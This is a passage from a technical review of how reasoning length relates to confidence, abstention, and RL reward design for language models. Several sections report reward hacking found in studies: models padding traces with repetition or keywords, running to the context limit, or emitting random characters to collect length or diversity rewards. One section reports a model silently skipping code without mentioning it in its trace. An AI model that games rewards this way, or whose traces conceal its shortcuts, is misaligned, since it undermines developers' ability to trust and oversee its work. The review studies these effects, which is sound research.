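A model's score can rise even when its selective accuracy falls. In an invented example, a model answers 6 of 30 problems with short traces, all correctly, and 15 with long traces, 13 of them correctly. Its selective accuracy falls from 100% to 87%. With a penalty of one point per error, its score still rises from 6 to 11, because seven of the nine new answers (78%) are correct and only 50% need to be correct to break even. With a penalty of 20 points, 95% of the new answers would need to be correct to break even, and the score falls from 6 to −27.

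This is the main evidence that longer reasoning can help abstention, and it has several limits:

- One problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points on a test of 30, and the models always chose the most probable token, so the results don't show how much they would vary between sampled traces.
- More confidence in correct answers helps only if confidence in wrong ones rises less. The paper plots both but gives no overall measure of the separation, and s1-32B's answers were less well separated than R1-32B's.
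- As in other experiments that cut traces short, part of the improvement may come only from interrupting the model less.
- The model never decided to abstain. It always gave an answer, and a program withheld some of them.

The last point helps explain why these results look better than those on factual questions, where several models abstained less as they reasoned longer. R1-32B's answer rate also rose, but a program used a fixed threshold to select which answers to release.

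*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an answer's probability is a reliable signal once a model has finished reasoning. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, along with two Olmo and two Gemma models, and sampled eight responses to each of 1,171 questions. He fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's probability was positive with reasoning off (0.129) and negative with it on (−0.176). The weight was negative for all four reasoning models.

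A negative weight means that, if the other five signals stay the same, a more probable answer is more likely to be wrong, so the probability may still be useful alone. But the result fits Carlon and colleagues' finding that models are nearly certain of their answers after finishing a trace, even when the answers are wrong. Confidence may be more informative while a model is still working than after it has finished.

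Reasoning also slightly weakened another possible signal, agreement between samples. In all ten comparisons Althoubi made, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 benchmark, they matched 51% of the time instead of 38%. The AUROC of agreement for that model fell from 95% to 92% on MATH-500 and from 87% to 81% on the other four benchmarks, though this drop wasn't consistent across individual benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so a system could still score better with it despite a slightly worse signal.

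### Trace length compared with stated confidence

Trace length is a simpler signal, with a longer trace taken as a sign of lower confidence. Devic and colleagues tested it on ten question sets with six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. They compared it with the confidence the models stated when prompted for a phrase such as "Highly Likely", a number from 0 to 100, or their five best guesses.

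For every model, the average AUROC of reasoning length was within two or three points of the average for stated confidence. For OpenThinker2-32B, length's AUROC averaged 73%, ranging from 62% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 81% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The two signals contained partly different information. For the larger models, putting them on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

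Length can be measured without changing the prompt, and companies that hide their traces still return token counts. Stated confidence, by contrast, depends on how the request is worded and when the model answers it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model will solve the question, while confidence stated afterward estimates whether a particular answer is right. Only the second can take the trace into account.

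Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested length on newer models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, with four question sets. They also sorted the responses into ten groups by length and measured how well each signal worked within a group. Averages for the three models were:

| Signal | AUROC | AUROC among responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer length | 68.6% | 52.4% |
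| Model's judgment of whether its answer is true | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 67.3% | 65.9% |
| Disagreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| TokUR, which adds noise to the model in four extra runs | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| U-Lens, the method *U-Space* proposes | 71.1% | 69.2% |

Among responses of similar length, length necessarily loses nearly all its value. TokUR loses almost half its advantage over chance in this comparison, so much of what it measures is length. Next-token uncertainty loses little, so it contains information that length doesn't.

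Data from the same study can be used to estimate how much response length helps a system decide which questions to answer. If the system starts with the questions that got the shortest responses and gradually adds those with longer ones, the error rate among its answers, averaged over all answer rates, is 18.0%. If it added questions in random order, the average would be about 25.5%, the models' overall error rate.

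Researchers disagree about whether the signal comes from reasoning training. Devic and colleagues found that length was much less useful in the models their reasoning models were built from, and concluded that reasoning training creates the signal. Althoubi found that length worked about equally well on MATH-500 with and without reasoning, with average AUROCs of 87% and 88%. The best result came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training.

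Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the questions. Length's AUROC was 76–97% on open-ended questions and 52–80% on multiple-choice ones. But all the open-ended questions were about mathematics, so the subject may matter as much as the format.

Lucky guesses are one reason to expect lower AUROCs on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It gets 40% right, but half of those correct answers are guesses that no signal can distinguish from wrong guesses. Even a perfect signal of what the model knows would have an AUROC of only 75%.

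Length also transfers poorly between tasks. For every model Althoubi tested, its AUROC was 8 to 22 points lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. In some tasks, longer traces go with better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 with its shortest quarter of traces and 0.58 with its longest. The differences in that study were small, but a system that abstained on the longest traces would have withheld some of the model's better answers. Anyone who uses length as a warning sign has to check that it works for their model and type of question.

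### How length can predict errors without causing them

Length can predict errors if another factor, such as uncertainty about which method to use, makes the trace longer and the answer less reliable. Suppose a model is sure of its method on 60 questions, writes 2,000 tokens on each and gets 90% right. On another 40 it is unsure of its method, tries several, writes 8,000 tokens on each and gets 50% right. Length then predicts errors with an AUROC of 75%, about the same as for OpenThinker2-32B.

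Abstaining on the long traces would raise selective accuracy from 74% to 90%. With a three-point penalty for each error, the score would rise from −4 to 36. Cutting every trace to 2,000 tokens would make length useless for deciding when to abstain, because all the traces would be equally long. It wouldn't reduce the model's uncertainty about its method or remove the errors.

To separate length from correctness, Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, and filled the reasoning trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on). They checked that the model would still give its original answer at every length up to 20,000 tokens. A length threshold would have rated the same answer very reliable with an empty trace and very unreliable with a long one. The experiment shows that a trace can become much longer without the answer becoming wrong, though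 not that long reasoning is harmless, since counting isn't reasoning and the questions were easy.

Difficult questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors. Devic and colleagues found that trace length still predicted errors among questions that GPT-4o had rated as equally difficult, although such ratings can't capture everything that makes a question hard for a particular model.

They also tested whether GRPO itself produces the pattern. GRPO divides each response's training signal by its length, so a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division. Length's AUROC rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with GRPO and to 59.1% with Dr. GRPO, so the bias isn't needed to produce the pattern. The AUROC of stated confidence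 fell from 61.8% to 55.9% with GRPO and to 56.9% with Dr. GRPO.

Devic and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" after which the model could continue in many ways. Counting how often the 50 tokens with the most uncertainty appeared gave an average AUROC of 74% for OpenThinker2-32B, compared with 73% for length. But longer traces usually contain more of any common word. When Althoubi adjusted the count of hedging words for trace length, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 fell from 81% to 47%, so the count had predicted errors only because it rose with length.

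### An option to abstain at every token

A length threshold can stop a trace early, but it treats all traces of that length alike. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead let a system decide before each token whether to abstain, based on what the model has written so far. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, whenever it happens. The value of r represents the value of the alternative, such as passing the question to a person.

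This is the earlier scoring system on a different scale. Adding c to every score and dividing by 1 + c turns a correct answer into 1, a wrong one into 0 and an abstention into

r = c / (1 + c)

A reward of 0.5 for abstaining therefore corresponds to a penalty of one point for an error.

Let V_t be the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the first t tokens of the response. The system abstains as soon as V_t falls below a threshold r. If r is 0.5 and V_t goes from 0.70 to 0.58, 0.63 and then 0.46, the system abstains at the fourth value. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if V_t is known exactly, this rule's average reward is at least as high as that of never abstaining, always abstaining, or applying the same threshold only once, before the response begins.

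In practice, a small network estimates V_t from the model's hidden states. To train it, the researchers had the model write complete responses and labeled every position in a response 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of 100 responses that pass through similar states end in a correct answer, the network learns to output about 0.3 for those states. It therefore estimates how likely the final answer is to be correct, even if the current one is wrong.

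They tested the rule on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, choosing thresholds that produced particular abstention rates. When the system abstained on 90% of the questions in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, selective accuracy was:

| Model | No abstention | Best method deciding before the response | Best method deciding at token 100 | Deciding at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
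| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, where both models were already right 87–88% of the time, selective accuracy reached 92% at 10% abstention and 99% at 90% abstention. A network trained on one of the two problem sets also worked well on the other.

The gains on OlympiadBench come with a large drop in the number of correct answers. With 90% abstention, Phi-3-mini correctly answers only 6.4% of all questions, compared with 16% if it answers everything. If r is 0.5, its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.514, barely more than the 0.5 from abstaining on every question. For Qwen, the average reward is 0.541.

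The system usually abstained early. Even at a 10% abstention rate, it stopped within the first half of the response on average. At rates of 60–80%, it stopped after an average of 16 to 34 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. Neither model is trained to write long traces, so the timing could be very different for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens.

### What waiting is worth

The rule compares abstaining now with continuing to the end, but a system that continues can still abstain later. Suppose r is 0.5 and V_t is 0.4, because the model is about to try a method that has an even chance of suiting the problem. After 100 more tokens, V_t will be 0.8 if the method works and 0 if it doesn't. The rule abstains at once and earns 0.5. A system that waits can answer in the first case and abstain in the second, which earns

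½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.65

Davidov and colleagues call the difference the "option value of waiting". They show that deciding at a later fixed position can outperform their rule when a trace recovers after V_t has fallen below r. Their exact condition for abstaining is that continuing, with the option to abstain later, is worth less than r. They say the simpler rule satisfies this condition, but in this example it doesn't.

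They prove that the rule is optimal if the model already chooses the best continuation at every step. But in that case V_t never changes along a trace, so the system either abstains before the first token or never abstains. The guarantee therefore covers only cases in which continuing the trace gives no new information about whether to abstain.

This reward also has no penalty for generating tokens. If V_t is known exactly, a system that always waits until the end to decide will get at least as much reward on average as one that stops earlier, because it has more information when it decides. The benefit of stopping early is the computation it saves. Davidov and colleagues compared their rule with decisions made before the response and at one early position, but not at the end, so the experiments don't show how much stopping early reduces accuracy.

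If each token carries a penalty, the system should continue reasoning only when the expected gain in reward exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. In the example, waiting adds 0.15 to the expected reward, so the system should continue if the penalty for 100 tokens is less than 0.15. If V_t were 0.1 and couldn't rise above 0.3 whatever the model wrote next, the system would abstain anyway, so further tokens would be wasted. More reasoning before abstaining is useful when it could still change the decision, however long the trace is.

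## Training rewards for longer or shorter reasoning

Besides applying a stopping rule to a model's reasoning traces, a developer can train the model to write longer or shorter ones. Rewarding length usually makes traces longer. On tasks that have correct answers, the clearest gains in accuracy have come from rewards that also depend on correctness.

### Longer traces without a length reward

Traces can grow during training even when the reward depends only on correct answers. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models' traces grew until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell because many responses ran past the limit.

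Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, attribute part of such growth to GRPO's division of the training signal by response length. Apart from the limits on how far the model may move at once, GRPO maximizes

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ

where G is the number of responses to the question, Lᵢ is the length of response i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. Each token therefore has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ. With an advantage of −0.6, that is −0.0006 in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens and −0.00006 in one of 10,000, so training discourages the short one's tokens ten times as strongly. Among correct responses, the same division favors short ones.

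Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards as well as the division by length. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer with both methods, but only the GRPO responses kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Wrong answers to the test questions were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. The researchers also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose published formula doesn't include it.

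According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias shortens responses when the model's accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. The paper describes the effect as small in GRPO, where correct and wrong responses roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related method that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also adds terms to the sum, so the division alone doesn't explain the growth. They attribute it instead to training making the token that ends a response less probable after a wrong answer, so the model is more likely to continue next time. But training also lowers the probability of every other token in the wrong response, and those tokens all continued it. Their argument doesn't establish which effect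 is larger.

Their experiment is more persuasive. They used PPO to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. The responses still grew longer as the training loss fell, although no correct answer had ever rewarded the extra reasoning. Fatemi and colleagues derive an average loss that is approximately proportional to

−R / (T · (1 − λ))

where R is the reward minus the value predicted just before the end, T is the response length and λ is a setting, usually 0.95. If R is −0.5, this gives 0.01 for 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for 10,000. The T comes from averaging the loss over the response, which is the same division that Liu and colleagues criticize, so the two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests.

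### Rewarding every long trace

Adding a direct reward for length is simple, but it can make a model worse. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained small models to choose and call software tools. The basic reward ranged from −3 to 3 for calling the right tools correctly, plus up to 1 for the right format. In one experiment, they added

R_length = min(L / 512, 1)

where L is the length of the trace. In another, the target rose gradually from 512 to 1,024 during training. These are the models' overall scores on a test of tool use:

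| Model | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 33.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% |

Traces generally grew longer, especially those of the Qwen models, but the fixed target improved only Llama's score, and by less than a point. The smallest model lost most on requests that none of the available tools fit. It handled 56% of these correctly without the length reward and 5% with the fixed target.

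The exploitation was clearer in a study of mathematical reasoning. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, used the reward

R = L / L_max + C

where L_max is the longest response that fits in the model's context, and C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A longer response earned more whether or not it was right. Responses grew until many of them ran out of room before giving an answer, and accuracy fell.

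The formula makes never finishing a good strategy on hard questions. If an unfinished response counts as wrong, a model that runs to the limit earns 0, because the length bonus cancels the penalty. A model that answers after a quarter of the limit, with probability p of being right, earns 2p − 0.75 on average, which is less than 0 when p is below 37.5%.

GRPO can strengthen the incentive to write more. If only correctness is rewarded and every response to a question is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A length term makes the rewards differ, and GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by their standard deviation. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, four wrong responses of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training on that question teaches the model only to write more.

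Chen and colleagues tried several other ways to encourage longer responses, such as training only on questions where correct responses were longer on average than wrong ones. All of them hurt accuracy except a reward for using words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", capped at 20 per response. They conclude that longer responses are a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause. The exception is only weak evidence that the model reasoned better, since it could have earned the reward just by adding those words.

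A model can also collect a length reward by repeating itself. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with a bonus for every token and found that, later in training, longer traces tended to loop more often. But in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which rewarded format and length without checking answers, verbatim repetition fell within 15 training steps and stayed low. That paper measured repetition by the longest passage that occurs twice, which wouldn't detect a model that pads its trace by restating the same point in new words.

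### Rewarding length after wrong answers

Yeo and colleagues tested a reward that depended on both length and correctness. It rewarded short correct answers more than long correct ones, and penalized short wrong answers more than long wrong ones. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this reward kept trace length and training accuracy more stable and improved test results. When they instead made the reward for correct answers increase with length, traces grew very rapidly.

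Reasoning traces also became longer when the reward for correct answers was lower relative to the reward for wrong ones. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, since a model that gains less from a correct answer must be more confident before it is worthwhile to stop reasoning and answer.

With enough training, though, the model learned to lengthen its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases improved test results and shortened the traces.

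Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, built both ideas into a method called Length-Incentivized Exploration. For each question, they set a target equal to the length of the original model's response plus a fixed increment ΔL. The length term is

- R_len = −η · (L_target − L) if the answer is wrong and L is below L_target
- R_len = 0 otherwise

with η = 0.3/9,000. If the original model wrote 2,000 tokens and ΔL is 500, the target is 2,500. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens then loses 0.05, a wrong one of 2,500 or more loses nothing, and a correct one earns 1 at any length. A second term subtracts a fixed amount when the same run of ten tokens recurs more than ten times.

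The table shows average accuracy without and with the method on five mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Model | Training method | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GSPO | 30.6% → 38.2% | 49.5% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 43.6% → 46.9% | 63.0% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GSPO | 49.4% → 53.8% | 66.1% → 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSPO | 56.3% → 58.8% | 70.5% → 73.4% |

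These comparisons are stronger evidence than most because the baseline models had the same kind of training without the added terms. The gains weren't uniform, and with GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. The models in the table started without reasoning training. On a version of Qwen3-4B that had already received further training, the gain in mathematics was 2 points.

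Wang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. With only the length term, accuracy rose, but traces became extremely long and increasingly repetitive. With only the repetition penalty, traces stayed short. Accuracy was highest and most stable with both terms.

The size of the target also mattered. Increments of 100 and 500 tokens worked, but an increment of 8,000 made the model repeat itself in loops. Training capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so the model could almost never have reached that target, and almost every wrong answer would have lost points for being too short.

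The researchers attribute the gains to wider exploration, which they measure by counting the distinct ten-token sequences in a trace. This count correlated with length at more than 0.96, but a longer text can contain more distinct sequences whether or not they are useful. When the researchers rewarded the count directly, the model wrote random characters and irrelevant mathematical symbols, and accuracy dropped. The accuracy results therefore support the method better than the explanation does.

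GRPO penalizes wrong answers less when they are longer, which Liu and colleagues consider a defect. Wang and colleagues' method deliberately adds to this effect, but only up to a target length. They didn't compare it with Dr. GRPO, so it is unclear how much the length term adds once the original bias is gone.

### Choosing the direction for each question

A wrong answer doesn't always mean the model should have reasoned longer. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from Qwen3 models and found that accuracy varied with length mainly on questions the models got right 25–75% of the time. On these, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response. The lengths varied naturally, so bad starts to the reasoning may explain part of the pattern.

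Their method, CARE, uses the sampled responses to decide whether to reward or penalize length. It sorts the responses to a question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward is

r = y + d · L / L_max

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction d is 1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie. Here is an invented example with four responses to each of two questions and a limit of 6,000 tokens:

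| Length | Question A | Reward | Question B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | correct | 0.83 | wrong | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | correct | 0.67 | correct | 1.33 |
| 4,000 | wrong | −0.67 | correct | 1.67 |
| 5,000 | correct | 0.17 | correct | 1.83 |

For question A, the shorter half has two correct responses and the longer half has one, so d is −1. For question B, the longer half does better, so d is 1. A correct response always earns more than a wrong one to the same question. But GRPO compares each reward with the average, which is 0.25 for question A. The correct 5,000-token response earns less than that, so training makes it less probable. If every response is wrong, the halves tie and the length term is zero, so the model isn't trained for length alone.

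With only 16 responses per question, chance often decides whether length is rewarded or penalized. If a model is right half the time regardless of length, the longer eight and shorter eight responses will tie in accuracy only about 20% of the time, so length is rewarded or penalized in the other 80%. Over many training steps, these random rewards and penalties should largely cancel out. He et al. tried making the length term smaller when the difference in accuracy was small, but this gave slightly lower average accuracy and longer traces.

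Average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

CARE scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GRPO and used 8–11% fewer tokens. GRPO alone accounts for most of the reduction from the original length. It shortened traces here probably because these models already wrote long ones and training stopped them at 6,144 tokens. The tests had a limit of 16,384 tokens. The original models averaged over 12,000 on the contest problems, so they must often have reached that limit, and part of the trained models' improvement may come from finishing within it.

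### Penalties for length

Length penalties can save many tokens without lowering accuracy, and Nohara and colleagues found that a moderate penalty even raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model. But when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the reward r = y − L/L_max, which penalizes every token, its traces became shorter only at first. Accuracy held during this early phase, but later in training the average length rose again, mainly because wrong responses grew longer. He and colleagues suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

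In a 2026 experiment on the side effects of length penalties, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a penalty that applied only to correct answers. A wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned

1 − α · σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the response was longer than the average correct response to that question, and σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earned 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earned 0.89 and one a standard deviation longer earned 0.71. The strongest penalties cut output to about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though the researchers sampled only one response per problem at each check.

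On other tasks, the model took more shortcuts. Asked to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one, the original model was right 94% of the time, usually after going through every word. The model trained with α = 0.4 was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at once. When told to work step by step, it went through every word again.

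In a programming task, the model whose reasoning had been shortened the most made the requested change but often left out later code that it only had to copy. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed a change, performance recovered fully. The decision to leave code out didn't appear in the traces, so someone who read only the traces would have missed it.

One favorable side effect was that when the shortened model changed its answer to follow a hint, it was more likely to state in its trace that it had relied on the hint. This held even against traces of the same length from the original model. Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite in 2025, but they counted any mention of the hint, including cases where the model claimed to ignore it. A comparison of 100 ordinary conversations showed no obvious change in hallucinations, confusion or tone.

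### Conditions for a useful length reward

A length reward is most likely to help on questions that the model sometimes solves, because more reasoning can then change the result. If the model never solves a question, training with a length reward can reinforce only padding. If the model always solves a question, writing more can't improve its accuracy.

The sizes of the rewards and penalties also matter. A correct answer should earn more than any wrong one, and reaching the length limit without answering should never earn more than giving an answer. The target length should be achievable, and the penalty for repetition should exceed any reward for the extra length. In Wang and colleagues' method, a wrong answer can lose at most about 0.3 for being short, which is less than the penalty for repetition. But a check for repeated phrases can't detect padding that varies its wording, so developers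 also need to measure accuracy on new questions.

The methods of Wang et al. and He et al. both require a known correct answer for each training question. If the grader counts every abstention as wrong, Wang et al.'s reward penalizes a brief, justified "I don't know" just as it penalizes a hasty mistake.

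## Training rewards for reasoning before abstention

Training that rewards only correct answers makes models abstain less, even on questions that have no answer. Also rewarding correct abstention reverses most of this effect. It is much less clear whether the amount of reasoning before an abstention matters, because the closest experiments changed several things at once.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

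If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response, including abstention, earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

GRPO passes this incentive on to the model. When some responses to a question are correct, wrong answers and abstentions get the same negative advantage, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a position paper, argues that training of this kind "selects against decline across the entire training distribution". That claim is slightly too strong for GRPO, because a question with no correct responses provides no learning signal. The pressure against abstaining comes from questions the model sometimes solves, and the tendency to answer then carries over to the others.

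Rewarding only correct answers can quickly reduce abstention. *EchoSpec* (2026) describes a search agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, that earned a reward only when its answer exactly matched the reference. Before training, the agent abstained on 47% of test questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same effect in mathematics. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, each followed by an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. All four models abstained less on unanswerable questions after training. Abstention recall for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, the set of unanswerable word problems. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax.

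### Rewarding correct abstention

Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward of 1. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by deleting or blurring a key fact, for example. The results compare training without and with them:

| Model | Abstention recall, altered contest problems | Abstention recall, factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
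|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model hardly learned to abstain on the altered problems until unanswerable versions made up 30% of its training set. Shi and colleagues take the gains on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable and all the answerable questions were math problems, so a model would also have scored well by abstaining on anything that didn't look like a math problem.

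The reward itself may explain some of the lost accuracy. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given what the model has worked out so far, and q the chance that the model would get it right if it is answerable. Abstaining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u) · q, so abstaining is better when

u > q / (1 + q)

For an easy question with q = 0.9, the model should abstain only if u is above 47%. For a hard one with q = 0.1, it should abstain if u is above 9%, because it loses little by not answering. The drops in accuracy on AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, would fit this, but accuracy on a set of harder olympiad problems fell by only 1 or 2 points.

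The training set also contained mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's alterations correct. The rest included problems that could still be solved, and training rewarded the model for abstaining on them.

### How much an abstention should earn

A reward for every abstention, justified or not, can push a model to abstain on almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a reward that pays b for "I don't know", r for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p when it answers, answering earns p · r on average. They predicted that the model would keep answering if

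p · r / b > 1

and would otherwise drift toward abstaining. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right on 70.1% of the grade-school problems it answered, so with r = 1 the predicted tipping point is b = 0.701. In their experiments, which also covered logic and programming tasks, no run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse. For the math task, collapse means that the model answers at most 20% of the problems. At low enough ratios, every run on that task did collapse.

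The tipping point can move because the model's accuracy, p, changes during training. A model that becomes more accurate while it still answers often enough can avoid a collapse that its original accuracy would predict. A small change in the reward for abstaining can therefore produce a very different model, and the best reward depends on how good the model is at the task.

Penalizing wrong answers is another way to balance answering against abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) analyzes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under this reward, the model should abstain when p, its chance of answering correctly, is below 50%. The paper proposes replacing the 0 with a reward that depends on how often the model solves the question: 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. If the reward is linear between those values, it equals 1 − 2p. Answering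 earns 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold stays at 50%, but the gap between the average rewards for answering and abstaining doubles.

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the concern is that search agents abstain too soon, because writing a refusal is easier than searching in several steps. The paper calls this "lazy refusal". It counters the problem with a smaller reward for abstaining where the model has a chance of success. The basic reward for abstaining is

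1 − p^γ

where p is the estimated chance of a correct answer. If p is 0.25 and γ is 1, abstaining earns 0.75. If γ is 0.5, it earns only 0.5, so the agent has more reason to keep searching. A second adjustment lowers the reward further when the agent abstains too often during training. Neither adjustment depends on the length of the trace. The reward makes a hasty abstention less attractive without paying the agent for writing more.

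### The search for a direct test

A more direct approach would be to add a reward bonus for longer reasoning before an abstention. Five searches of arXiv found no experiment that isolates the effect of such a bonus, though one may exist elsewhere.

Rewarding longer reasoning before an abstention might make a model abstain more often just because abstaining earns more. Suppose a correct abstention normally earns 1, and the new reward adds a bonus that grows with the length of the reasoning trace, reaching 0.2 at 1,000 tokens. A correct abstention could then earn up to 1.2. Lowering the base reward to 0.8 would make the experiment fairer by keeping the maximum at 1. The researchers would also have to measure how often the model abstains on answerable questions, and check whether the added text contains any useful reasoning.

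Qian and colleagues tested a general length reward, and it made their smallest model much worse at recognizing requests that no tool could meet, a decision close to abstention. That result is not encouraging for rewarding reasoning before abstention, but their reward applied to every trace, whatever the model decided.

### Judge-Then-Solve

Part of the training method Judge-Then-Solve comes closest to a bonus for deliberating before abstaining. Gu and colleagues proposed the method after finding that models often notice missing information and answer anyway. It makes the model begin its trace with a short judgment, in which the model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing, and concludes that the question is answerable or unanswerable. If the model concludes "unanswerable", it must end its trace there and abstain.

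The models first learned to imitate 1,091 examples that GPT-5.2 had written in this format. They then trained with GRPO, using eight responses per question. A response earned 1 for following the format and another 1 if its final reply agreed with its judgment. If it did both, it also earned a task reward. GPT-4o classified each reply as an abstention, a correct answer or a wrong answer.

| Question | Response | Task reward | Length term |
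|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Answers | 0 | from 0.1 (shortest) to −0.1 (longest) |
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 | from −0.1 (shortest) to 0.1 (longest) |
| Answerable | Abstains | −1 | from −0.1 (shortest) to 0.1 (longest) |

The length term applies only to failures. It compares each failed response with other failures of the same type in the training batch. If L is the response's length, and L_min and L_max are the shortest and longest lengths among those failures, then

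ℓ = (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

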